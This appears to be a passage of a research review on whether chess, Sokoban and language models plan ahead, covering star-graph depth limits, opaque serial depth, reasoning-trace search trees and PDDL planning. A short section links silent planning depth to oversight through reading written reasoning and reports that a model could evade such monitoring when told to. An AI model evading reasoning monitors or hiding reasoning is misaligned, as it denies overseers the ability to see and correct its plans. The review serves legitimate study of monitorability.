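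Ruoss and colleagues' comparison of network depths is also inconclusive. Smaller versions of the network, all with the same number of parameters, solved 55 per cent of puzzles with 2 layers, 41 per cent with 4, 80 per cent with 8 and 81 per cent with 16, and 32 layers brought no further gain. More layers may allow more steps of look-ahead, as they suggest, but could also help a network recognise more complicated patterns.

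In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Leela's developers describe this work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. But the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied also learned from the results of an earlier Leela's searches. Training on search results therefore doesn't determine whether a network recognises good moves or works them out by looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues point out that the two networks are similar in design and strength, so the one trained on Stockfish's ratings may look ahead too.

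### Observations that separate the two accounts

A network could earn a high rating and succeed in new positions either by planning or by matching patterns. Researchers can test which it does by editing its representation of a particular future move. If the network only recognised promising positions, it would have no such representation, so researchers could not redirect its play this way. The Sokoban network passes this test because it followed the route that researchers wrote in. The Leela experiments are less conclusive because they mostly removed or corrupted information instead of writing in a different third move. A learned pattern such as "a knight can reach g6 and a rook can reach h4" would also fail if information about h4 were wrong. Cruz therefore leaves open whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

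The Sokoban networks also improve when they have more time before acting. This suggests that they search, because extra time lets a search go further but doesn't improve an answer looked up in a table. Leela's network always makes one pass through 15 layers, so researchers cannot run the same test on it.

It also matters whether a network reuses the same mechanism in new situations. The Sokoban network's weights extended routes on a board 16 times the size of its training boards. In Leela, one attention head is used for the third, fifth and sometimes seventh moves, which suggests a general procedure, but the head's role depends on the type of puzzle, which suggests more specialised patterns.

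There is strong evidence that the Sokoban networks plan. In difficult tactical positions, Leela very probably computes some of the later moves and combines this with a great deal of pattern recognition. Ruoss and colleagues tested only the output of the network trained on Stockfish's ratings, so it could be computing future moves or relying on pattern recognition alone.

### What carries over to language models

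These studies show that a network can learn to prepare later moves in its hidden states even when it is trained only to choose a good next move. Nothing in that result is specific to board games. Language models may also discard answers they have already worked out. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Halawi and others in which false examples in the prompt led language models to give wrong answers, although the right ones could be read from their middle layers.

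However, the game networks had advantages that most language models lack. Their training rewarded good play directly, while a language model first learns to continue text of every kind, including records of bad games. The game networks also receive the whole board at every move, but Othello-GPT and language models that read game records have to work out the board from a list of moves.

The chess networks did not have to learn all the rules. Leela's input encodes which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move, and its output step removes illegal moves. The network trained on Stockfish's ratings chooses only among legal moves. A language model has to learn from text how the pieces move, and may use some of its limited number of layers to work out which moves are possible.

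Ruoss and colleagues also tested a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which solved 66.5 per cent of their puzzles when given a text record of each game. Like Leela's rating, that score reveals little about whether the model looks ahead, and the tests that worked on Leela are harder to apply to a language model. In Leela, the obvious place to look for information about h4 is the hidden state of that square. In a written record of a game, "h4" may appear several times or not at all, so researchers would first have to find where the model stores the future move.

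## How many steps can a model work out without writing anything down?

Leela's network chooses every chess move in one pass through 15 layers, and the signs of look-ahead in it fade at about the seventh move. A language model that answers a question with a single token, without written reasoning, is limited in a similar way because it also has only one pass through its layers to work out the answer.

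### The longest chain of operations

Within a forward pass, information travels from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. The model can get around this limit only by writing a token, which the last layer produces and which becomes input to the first layer on the next pass.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the limit by splitting a network into simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and counting the longest chain of operations between one readable token and the next. For example, adding eight numbers takes a chain of three additions, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. The longest chain is at most 4,490 operations in Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters,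 and at most 11,662 in the one with 27 billion.

These are tiny operations, so the totals do not mean thousands of planning steps. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, hidden states of d numbers and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

With d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, each layer uses 82 operations. Doubling the length of the hidden states adds only four operations per layer, so a model can grow a lot without becoming much deeper.

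Whether a model of fixed depth can solve a problem depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel. If widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one of these problems is planning in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for actions with uncertain results.

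Finding a route through a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, is easier because a network can join partial routes. Once one layer has found the two-step routes, the next can combine them into four-step routes. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead in a graph, which is 5 steps with five layers and 33 with eight. The proof constructs such a network but does not show that ordinary training would produce one.

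### A puzzle without local clues

Much of the evidence about what models actually learn from training comes from star graphs. A star graph has a source node with k branches leading away from it, each m nodes long. The target is the last node of one branch, and the model must name the first node after the source on the path to it.

For k = 3 and m = 3, suppose the source is node 12, the target is node 1, and the branches are 12–7–2–9, 12–4–8–1 and 12–5–3–6. The model receives the nine links in random order, "8 1, 12 5, 2 9, 4 8, 12 7, 3 6, 12 4, 7 2, 5 3", and should answer 4.

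Nothing near the source favours 4 over 5 or 7. Each of them has one link to the source and one link outwards, all the branches are equally long, and the numbers are random. A model that uses only the source's neighbours will be right a third of the time. It could instead follow all three branches outwards at once to find which one reaches 1, but then it would have to keep track of three routes.

Tracing back from the target is simpler. Node 1 appears in only one link, with 8. The other link of 8 is with 4, and the other link of 4 is with the source, so the answer is 4. There is never a choice to make, but each look-up needs the result of the one before, and the number of look-ups is m. (With m = 2 the answer is just the target's only neighbour, so tests of look-ahead start at m = 3.)

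### Failure under next-token training

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained two GPT-style transformers and Mamba, a network with a different design, to write the whole path, here "12, 4, 8, 1". The networks learned 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about as often as random guessing between branches would.

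Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the way next-token training presents the answer. When the network learns to predict 8, it is given the correct 4, so it only has to find the link "4 8". They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works for every node except the first. Once a network has learned it, predicting the later nodes no longer trains it to trace back from the target.

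That leaves the first node as the only useful training signal, and it is hard to learn from. One wrong look-up makes the answer wrong, so a network that gets two of three look-ups right receives no more reward than one that gets none right. If there were ten possible operations at each step, there would be 1,000 combinations for three steps and 100,000 for five.

Two experiments support this explanation. Given a randomly chosen first node, the networks nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target. When trained to write the path in reverse, from target to source, the networks performed much better, and even those trained from scratch solved the task.

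### Success with a mixture of depths

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) got a very different result with a transformer of only six layers. They trained it on 883 million examples, using varied graphs of up to 41 nodes, and asked only for the next node on the way to the goal. The examples needed 1 to 20 steps of look-ahead, with each number of steps equally common. On new graphs, the transformer was nearly perfect across this range.

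The researchers then traced which parts of the input affected which computations. Each node's hidden state held a set of nodes reachable from it, and successive layers merged these sets, much like the construction that joins partial routes. But the network did not learn the most efficient way to merge them. A version trained on at most 12 steps also handled 13 and 14, but no more.

The paper's title reflects its results on larger graphs. As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and making the network bigger did not help. So a small transformer can search well beyond ten steps in one forward pass, but it may not learn to, even with unlimited examples.

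### Discovering a strategy and executing it

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, April 2026) argues that the two results are compatible because discovering a strategy is different from executing it. A network that has learned to trace back two steps needs only one more repetition of the same operation to trace back three, so training on problems of mixed depths lets it build up the strategy gradually. A network trained only on five-step problems has to find all five steps before it gets any reward.

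To test discovery alone, they trained each model on graphs of a single depth and asked only for the first node. The Clever Hans cheat is then impossible, because the answer contains no later nodes. They tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches and corrected accuracy for guessing, so that a skill of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. A model has latent planning capacity at depth m if

Skill(k, m) ≥ τ(k, N) for at least one of the five values of k.

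Here N is the number of test graphs, and τ is set so high that a guesser would reach it less than once in 100,000 tests. The table shows for how many of the five branch numbers each model passed after training:

| Model | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch, 1.6 million parameters | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
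| Qwen2.5-32B | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The small transformer learned to work out three steps, and the best fine-tuned language models learned to work out five. Bachmann and Nagarajan's graphs with five-node paths, counting the source, have m = 4. Their networks failed at that depth, as did the small transformer.

Lack of layers does not explain these limits. Giving the small transformer 32 layers instead of eight did not get it past three steps. Qwen3-32B solved five-step graphs with four and five branches but failed on the smaller ones with two or three. This is easier to explain if finding the strategy is partly a matter of luck than if the computation was too long for the model. The amount of training may also have mattered. To limit costs, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 100 examples for each type of graph and the 32-billion-parameter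 models on 2,000. They argue that more data would be unlikely to help, because the failures were so abrupt, but they could not rule it out.

Models could apply a strategy to deeper graphs than they could learn it from. Those fine-tuned only on five-step graphs stayed above chance on graphs of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. (Eight is the paper's headline figure, but the paper also describes GPT-4o as succeeding up to four steps beyond its training depth, which would make nine.) When the fine-tuned models failed on deeper graphs, they often named a node on the correct branch, but not the first one. This accounted for 95 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. In the example above, that would mean answering 8 instead of 4, as if the model had started tracing back from the target and run out of steps.

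The clearest evidence for the distinction comes from the small transformer. The researchers first taught it to write out the nodes from the target back to the answer, then removed the written nodes from the training examples one at a time. The model could then solve six-step graphs with two branches perfectly without writing anything, twice as many steps as it had learned to handle without this training. With three or more branches, it still failed beyond three steps, so the network's capacity also sets a limit.

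When allowed to keep their written steps, all the fine-tuned Qwen models were almost perfect at twenty steps, the most tested, after about 20 training updates. Writing helps so much here because each step back is a single look-up. Searches with dead ends are harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues also trained small transformers to write out such searches step by step, but the models still had trouble as the graphs grew. Ma and Sojoudi prove that two layers are enough for such a search when the model writes each step, and that a network can learn it from suitable examples.

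### What a ceiling of seven steps means

GPT-5.4 reached seven steps, the most of any model in the study without deeper practice. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for it, so the researchers put three solved examples in the prompt. They also turned its reasoning off. Its average skill was 0.99 at four steps, 0.82 at five and 0.63 at six. It still did better than chance at seven steps for at least one number of branches, but not at eight.

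A model can do better than chance and still be unreliable. In a test of 100 graphs with ten branches, guessing gets 10 right on average, and 26 is enough to pass. At six steps with ten branches, GPT-5.4 had a skill of 0.36, which means it was right about 42 per cent of the time. Someone who needed the right first step nearly every time could rely on it for about four steps.

The strict threshold can also miss a weak ability. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 gets credit for five steps. At six steps, its skill was between 0.10 and 0.23 for all five branch numbers, always below the threshold, although with ten branches it was only one correct answer short. A guesser would be very unlikely to score this far above chance on the 500 graphs combined, so GPT-5.4 would probably have gotten credit for six steps on a larger test.

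### Training on more than the next token

If next-token training is the obstacle, a different training objective might remove it. Bachmann and Nagarajan hid all the correct earlier nodes during training, so the network had to predict the entire path from the graph. The networks usually could not learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they also learned to solve new graphs.

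Multi-token prediction is a milder version of this idea. The network has extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead from the same hidden state. At node 12 in the example, it has to predict both 4 and 8, and it cannot get 8 by looking up the link from 4, because it hasn't seen 4 yet. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on graphs with two branches and m = 4. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent regardless of the number of examples. Predicting one extra token raised it to 100 per cent with 500,000 examples. The model used the extra outputs only during training, and the finished model still wrote one token at a time.

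Huang and colleagues explain the improvement by analysing a two-layer network on a smaller star graph. The extra output gives the first layer its own training signal, from which it learns to find the target. The second layer can then learn to find the node linked to the target, so the network ends up tracing the path backwards. Multi-token training therefore does more than block the cheat. It still did better in most settings on binary trees, where the cheat doesn't work because every node along the way branches.

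The gains on other problems varied. In 3-SAT, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds, accuracy rose from 10 per cent with ordinary training to 87 per cent when the network predicted seven tokens at once. In Countdown, where the task is to reach a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 60 to 65 per cent.

These results weaken the claim that a low ceiling is inherent to transformers. Some large models, including DeepSeek-V3, already use multi-token prediction in training. But the experiments used small networks and short paths, so they don't show how much further a large language model would get with this training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that training models to predict several tokens made ordinary next-token prediction noticeably worse. Its alternative, training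 a network to predict its own next hidden state, also did well on star graphs. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) adds that a model that behaves better after multi-token training may still be using shortcuts that ignore the rules of its environment.

### Other tasks and later models

Unlike many real problems, star graphs offer no clues along the way. Questions that combine several facts, such as where a film's director was born, give a rough comparison. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes mixed evidence from earlier work, in which models often failed to combine two facts without written reasoning even when they knew both. A later study, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, reports success with two and three facts. These chains are shorter than the ones in star graphs,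 but the model has to recall each link instead of finding it in the prompt.

Mathematics gives a less exact measure, since a competition problem has no fixed number of steps. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 per cent of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer at once, and 51 per cent when the prompt included meaningless filler, such as a row of numbers, before the answer. Filler gives the network more positions where it can compute in parallel, but it does not lengthen the longest chain of steps, because information still can't return to a lower layer. *Reading Between the Dots* shows that two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, do use these positions. When the researchers copied the stored contents of the filler positions from one problem into another, the answers changed accordingly.

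The most recent model in the star-graph results is GPT-5.4, from March 2026. There are signs that later models can do more without writing. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that it seemed to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" (quoted in Semafor, *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate*, 2026). Fortune (2026) covered a report that Astra uses recurrent depth, running the same layers more than once in a forward pass. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique. Sheffield and colleagues quote Pachocki as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

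Doubling a model's depth by repeating layers could still matter. Sheffield and colleagues found that open models have deepened so slowly that this doubling would equal years of ordinary growth. But if discovery is the main obstacle, extra depth alone will not produce longer plans, just as extra layers did not help the small transformer.

This matters to people who oversee AI systems by reading their written reasoning, because a model that cannot work out a long plan silently has to write some of it down where they can see it. OpenAI found in tests that Astra could evade such monitoring when told to. The company saw no evidence that the model hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

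Other designs could raise the limit much more than repeated layers do. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces text by revising a whole block of tokens over many rounds instead of adding one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that DiffusionGemma's longest chain of unreadable operations is up to 28.6 times as long as the corresponding Gemma 4 model's if nobody can interpret what DiffusionGemma passes from one round to the next, but only 1.1 times as long if people can.

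## Does look-ahead in written reasoning decide the move?

Written reasoning lets a model use more than one forward pass to choose a move. When reasoning models play board games, they often write out possible future moves, such as "if I play here, they have to block there, and then I win on the other side". Text like this describes look-ahead, but the model might have chosen the same move without writing it.

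*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives two examples from language models trained by reinforcement learning on a game like tic-tac-toe. In one, the board held two Xs, one O and six empty squares, but the written reasoning described two Os and a single empty square. In the other, the model wrote out a plan in which the opponent would reply on an occupied square. Both moves were optimal. The written reasoning probably didn't produce them, because it got the board wrong, but two hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens.

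### Search trees from four-in-a-row

Chen, Li and colleagues studied the question on a larger scale in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (May 2026). In their version of four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell of a four-by-nine board, and the first to line up four pieces wins. Each pair of 27 models played four games, for a total of 1,404. Thirteen models returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis used 9,696 full reasoning traces from the other 14.

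GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree. The first level contains the moves the model considered for itself, the next level the replies it expected from its opponent, and so on. The tree includes only moves named in the trace. For 140 traces, a person also drew the tree by hand. The two versions had an average similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical, and they agreed on the greatest depth for 98.6 per cent of these traces.

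The trees were shallow. Their maximum depth averaged 1.78 plies across models, with individual models ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. In the hand-drawn trees, about 800 entries were first moves, 190 were replies and 160 were deeper moves. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues estimated a depth of 4 to 6 for people playing the same game (*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, 2023).

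Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also searched more and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium. When Chen and colleagues used both breadth (the number of first moves considered) and depth to predict how often a model won, breadth was a significant predictor (p = 0.0025) and depth was not (p = 0.82). But they compared only 14 models, and those with broader trees also tended to have deeper ones, so the result is weak evidence that depth doesn't help.

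### Backing up values through a tree

To find out which parts of a tree influence the choice, the researchers compared simple choosers that use the tree in different ways. All of them score board positions with the same kind of value function, which counts features such as two or three pieces in a line. Suppose a trace considers two moves, X and Y, and two replies to each. The numbers are values for the player who is about to move:

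| First move | Value right after the move | Value after reply 1 | Value after reply 2 | Backed-up value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, so each move's backed-up value is the lower of its two reply values. In a deeper tree, the same procedure starts at the ends of the branches and works back, taking the highest value wherever the player moves and the lowest wherever the opponent does. The full-tree chooser uses the backed-up values and picks Y. The myopic chooser looks only at the position right after each first move and picks X.

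A discount chooser mixes the two values, with a weight γ between 0 and 1 on the backed-up value. The score for X is 5(1 − γ) − 4γ, or 5 − 9γ, and the score for Y is 3(1 − γ) + 2γ, or 3 − γ. The chooser picks X when γ is below 0.25 and Y when γ is above 0.25. Fitting γ to a model's actual moves estimates how much the deeper positions count in its choices.

Each chooser selects move i with probability e^V(i) divided by the sum of e^V over all the candidates, so a higher value makes a move more likely but not certain. The myopic chooser would play X 88 per cent of the time. For each of 13 language models, the researchers adjusted the feature weights until each chooser predicted that model's moves as well as it could. They left out the remaining model because it had produced too few usable trees.

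The myopic chooser predicted the moves of all 13 models better than the full-tree chooser did. On turns where only one chooser was right, the myopic chooser was right 1,236 times and the full-tree chooser 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. As a check, the researchers generated artificial moves with each chooser and tested whether their method correctly identified which chooser had made them. It did for 12 of the 13 models.

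The trees still contained useful information. A chooser that ignored them and rated every legal move did worse than choosers that used them. The difference was largest for models that considered only a few first moves, where the list of candidates already narrowed the choice considerably.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A chooser can predict a model's moves even if the written text does not cause them, so Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with its candidate move and the depth of every move it discussed. The researchers then deleted some of the paragraphs, returned the rest to the model that wrote them, and had it choose again without further reasoning.

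They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the decision. Deleting only those changed the move in at most 2.1 per cent of turns. The table shows how often the move changed when they also deleted parts of the analysis, with one figure for each of the three models:

| Also deleted | Analysis of the chosen move | Longest analysis of another move |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
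| All but paragraphs that discuss only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| As above, but also keeping paragraphs that discuss only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The written analysis therefore affects the choice, but the paragraphs about the first move are nearly enough to preserve it. Even after all the analysis of that move was removed, the models chose it again in 40 to 68 per cent of turns, so they could often find it from the board or the remaining text.

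However, the deeper look-ahead may still have influenced conclusions that the deletions left in place. For example, the researchers' rules would keep a paragraph that concludes "so the centre cell is strong" because it names only a first move, even if the model had reached that conclusion by looking four plies ahead. The experiment therefore shows only that the final choice hardly needs the text of the deeper look-ahead. A stricter test would change a predicted outcome deep in a line, say from a win to a loss, before the model had drawn any conclusion from it, and then let the model continue reasoning.

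### How far the myopic account can be trusted

If the verdicts had depended on deeper look-ahead, the full-tree chooser should have predicted the moves better. This argument depends on the quality of the value function, which is simple. Its features might describe positions well near the start of a line but badly further on, and deep search would then look useless even if the model relied on it. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 15 more general features. The myopic chooser still fitted every model better. γ was zero for ten models and 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three, so those three may give some weight to later positions.

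The myopic chooser can also avoid some positions where the opponent could win on the next ply, even though it doesn't examine replies. Its value function counts threes in a row, and an opponent with three in a row and an empty cell beside them can win that way. A language model that explicitly checked the reply would often make the same move.

The full-tree chooser also assumes that the extracted tree includes the opponent's best reply, but the text may not name it. If a player writes only "if they fail to block, I win here", the tree contains just a bad reply, and backing up its value makes the first move look better than the player believes it is. Some of the full-tree chooser's failures may come from missing replies like this, which the test with artificial moves can't reveal because it used the same trees.

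The comparison with people is even less exact, because van Opheusden and colleagues had to infer how people searched. They fitted a search program to people's moves and defined planning depth as the length of the best line in the program's tree. In games between people, the program predicted about 41 per cent of the moves. They acknowledge that a depth of 4 to 6 is more than players report, and that the later moves in these lines are only loosely planned. Their program also stops searching at random, often long after it has settled on a move. A version that stops once its choice is unlikely to change gives lower estimates. The human figure therefore includes search that makes no difference to the move, while the figure for language models includes only moves they wrote down.

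There is stronger evidence that people and language models differ in how they use search. Van Opheusden and colleagues needed a tree search to predict people's moves well, the reverse of the result for language models. But their players had some practice, and the estimated depth of search rose with experience. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all of which were new to the participants. A program that looks one step ahead captured how people chose moves in their first game. A language model that has read little about four-in-a-row may be more like these beginners than like regular players.

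Chen and colleagues analysed only models from 2025 or earlier, and the 14 with full traces did not include the strongest commercial ones. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extracted similar trees from newer models solving Go problems, in which a player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. The traces of Kimi-K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, were about five steps deep, where a step can be a move or a closing verdict. Their depth was almost the same for easy and hard problems, although accuracy without a list of options fell from 28 per cent on easy problems to 4 per cent on hard ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80 per cent of easy problems when given four moves to choose from, and 19 per cent of hard problems without options.

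The stronger models in this study named the right first move earlier and spent more of their search on it, which fits the importance of candidate moves in four-in-a-row. Longer reasoning did not reliably mean better search. Bai and colleagues did not test whether the deeper moves affected the choice of move, so nobody has shown that the myopic result holds for newer models or for another game.

### When the answer becomes readable

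If a model's answer was fixed before it began to write, the look-ahead it wrote could not have decided that answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (February 2026), Xu, Yu and colleagues tested for this with probes called Tele-Lens. Each probe transforms one hidden state and passes the result to the model's own output layer, which produces a prediction. The researchers trained the probes to predict the final answer from every point in the written reasoning. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning.

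One task was parity, which asks whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The models worked through the sequence in writing. The table shows the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Point in the written count | Qwen3-32B | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-last digit | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
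| After the last digit | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Highest value after that | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The prompt contained the whole sequence, so the models had the information they needed from the start. In another task, they had to decide from a list of links whether two points lay on the same ring. The answer became readable only after a model had written out a complete path or ring.

On easier questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probes found a rough signal of the answer within the first few tokens. This signal was less accurate than the model's own answers when it had to reply without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues describe it as a vague impression rather than the result of a finished plan. When they let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning if the early signal was strong, it did so on 16 per cent of the common-sense questions and none of the parity problems, with almost no loss of accuracy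 overall.

They also looked for signs that the model plans the reasoning itself. Probes could predict the length of the reasoning on parity problems, but that length follows from the number of digits. The probes did poorly on the ring problems, where the length depends on the path between the two points.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a similar contrast between easy and hard questions. On easy ones, probes of the model's hidden states could identify the final answer long before the written text indicated it. On harder ones, the answer became readable in the hidden states and in the text at about the same rate.

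A probe that finds the answer may be detecting only the words the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the hidden state just before it first named a wrong candidate. Probes identified that candidate 97 per cent of the time, but identified the model's eventual answer only 22 per cent of the time, close to the 19 per cent expected from guessing. The sudden rise in probe accuracy at the end of the parity problems may therefore occur partly because the model is about to state its answer. This doesn't affect the near-chance readings before the last digit.

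It also doesn't explain every early signal. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, Han and colleagues could read the final answer well above the baseline before the reasoning had mentioned any of the options.

Parity problems don't require look-ahead, but they show that written steps can determine an answer. The models did little better than chance when they had to answer directly, and their hidden states showed no sign of the answer until the count was complete, so the answer almost certainly came from the count. In four-in-a-row, however, a model can find a reasonable move by judging the present board, so it can write several plies of look-ahead and still choose its move by that judgement.

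### Models trained to search in writing

Language models can also learn to write out a search and choose a move based on its result. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) first trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on records of chess and three other board games. Given a position, it could list the legal moves, estimate the chance of winning after each one, and write out the position a move leads to.

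They then trained it further on written search trees. In each tree, the model lists the most promising moves, writes the position after each, rates the moves available there, and passes the values back to the first move by the same highest-and-lowest rule as the full-tree chooser. Strong game engines such as Stockfish supplied the ratings in the training trees. The prompt sets the depth and breadth of the search, and the model wrote a tree of the right shape in 99.6 per cent of 5,980 test positions.

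The model's chess rating rose as the researchers allowed larger searches, up to four moves wide and two levels deep. In one position, the model's first estimate favoured a move to d6. After writing out its three best moves and examining each one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The written look-ahead very probably decided the move in that position. However, Schultz and colleagues did not change the written values to test whether the choice would follow them, and the rise in rating could have other causes, such as the extra computation that longer text allows.

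They also had an ordinary program do the search, using the model only to predict positions and rate moves. With 2,000 simulated lines per move, this raised the estimated chess rating from 2923 to 3209. The program carries the ratings from later in each line back to the first move, so they are certain to affect which move it chooses. The result shows the model's predictions were good enough to search with, but not that a language model uses such predictions when it writes its own reasoning.

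These searches were not especially deep, so depth can't explain how they differ from the four-in-a-row traces. One difference is that the trained model writes a number for every move it considers and has been trained to combine those numbers. A general reasoning model writes its assessments in prose, often far apart, and must combine them when it chooses a move. Chen and colleagues suggest that transformers may do this poorly over a long text.

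Another difference is how reliable the imagined positions are. The chess model wrote the correct next position at least 99.6 per cent of the time, even on randomly generated boards. If a model often loses track of the board after two or three plies, it may do better to ignore what it wrote about them. Chen and colleagues also mention this possibility but did not test it. If it is correct, the myopic choices would be sensible for a model that predicts positions poorly, and better predictions might be enough to lengthen its planning horizon.

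The training reward may also matter. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models to write several possible continuations of a chess game and then commit to one. Unlike the trees of Schultz and colleagues, these continuations contain no values. The models then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded them only for playing every move of a puzzle's solution correctly. Afterward, they solved more puzzles at the first attempt. On hard puzzles, they began to choose correct moves they had almost never chosen before, but some wrong moves also became more likely. Rewarding the right moves can teach a model to use the lines it writes or simply to make better first guesses, and the puzzle scores don't show which happened.

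## Can models write long valid plans, and what fails first?

In a formal planning problem, a model must choose the whole sequence of actions in advance, whereas in a board game it sees the opponent's reply after each move. A program can check every action in the plan. Early language models did so badly on these problems that a group of planning researchers concluded the models could not plan at all.

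### A planning problem with three blocks

A planning problem consists of objects, the facts that hold at the start, a list of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Researchers usually write these problems in a formal notation called the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

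The standard example is Blocksworld, the block-stacking world that Emami and colleagues also used. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, call a block clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand that moves the blocks is not holding it. Suppose a blue block stands on a red one, a green block stands beside them on the table, and the goal is to have red on green. This plan works:

| Action | Preconditions | Main effects |
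|---|---|---|
| Unstack blue from red | hand empty, blue on red, blue clear | hand holds blue, red clear |
| Put down blue | hand holds blue | blue on table, hand empty |
| Pick up red | hand empty, red on table, red clear | hand holds red |
| Stack red on green | hand holds red, green clear | red on green, hand empty |

A validator is a program that starts from the initial facts, checks each action's preconditions before applying its effects, and checks the goal at the end. If the plan left out the second action, the validator would reject it at "pick up red", because the hand would still be holding the blue block. A valid plan doesn't have to be the shortest one. In an example from the *PlanBench* paper, GPT-4 used six actions where four were enough, and the researchers counted its plan as a success.

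The problem description states the whole transition function, so a model needs no prior knowledge of blocks, but it must apply the rules correctly many times in a row.

### The case that language models cannot plan

The sceptics were Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and their colleagues at Arizona State University. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they tested GPT-3, an instruction-tuned version of it, and the open model BLOOM on problems with at most five blocks. All three did poorly. When the instruction-tuned model found a plan, it often failed on the same problem after the researchers changed the worked example in the prompt.

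The position paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes what language models do as approximate retrieval, meaning that a model produces text resembling the plans in its training data without working out whether the actions fit together. It concludes that language models cannot plan by themselves but can suggest candidate plans for a reliable outside program to check.

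Their best evidence came from changing the names. In Mystery Blocksworld, unrelated words replace the names of the actions and facts, but the problems are otherwise identical. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions, because it never uses what the names mean. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported these results on 600 problems with three to five blocks, without a worked example in the prompt:

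| System | Ordinary names | Unrelated words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 37% |
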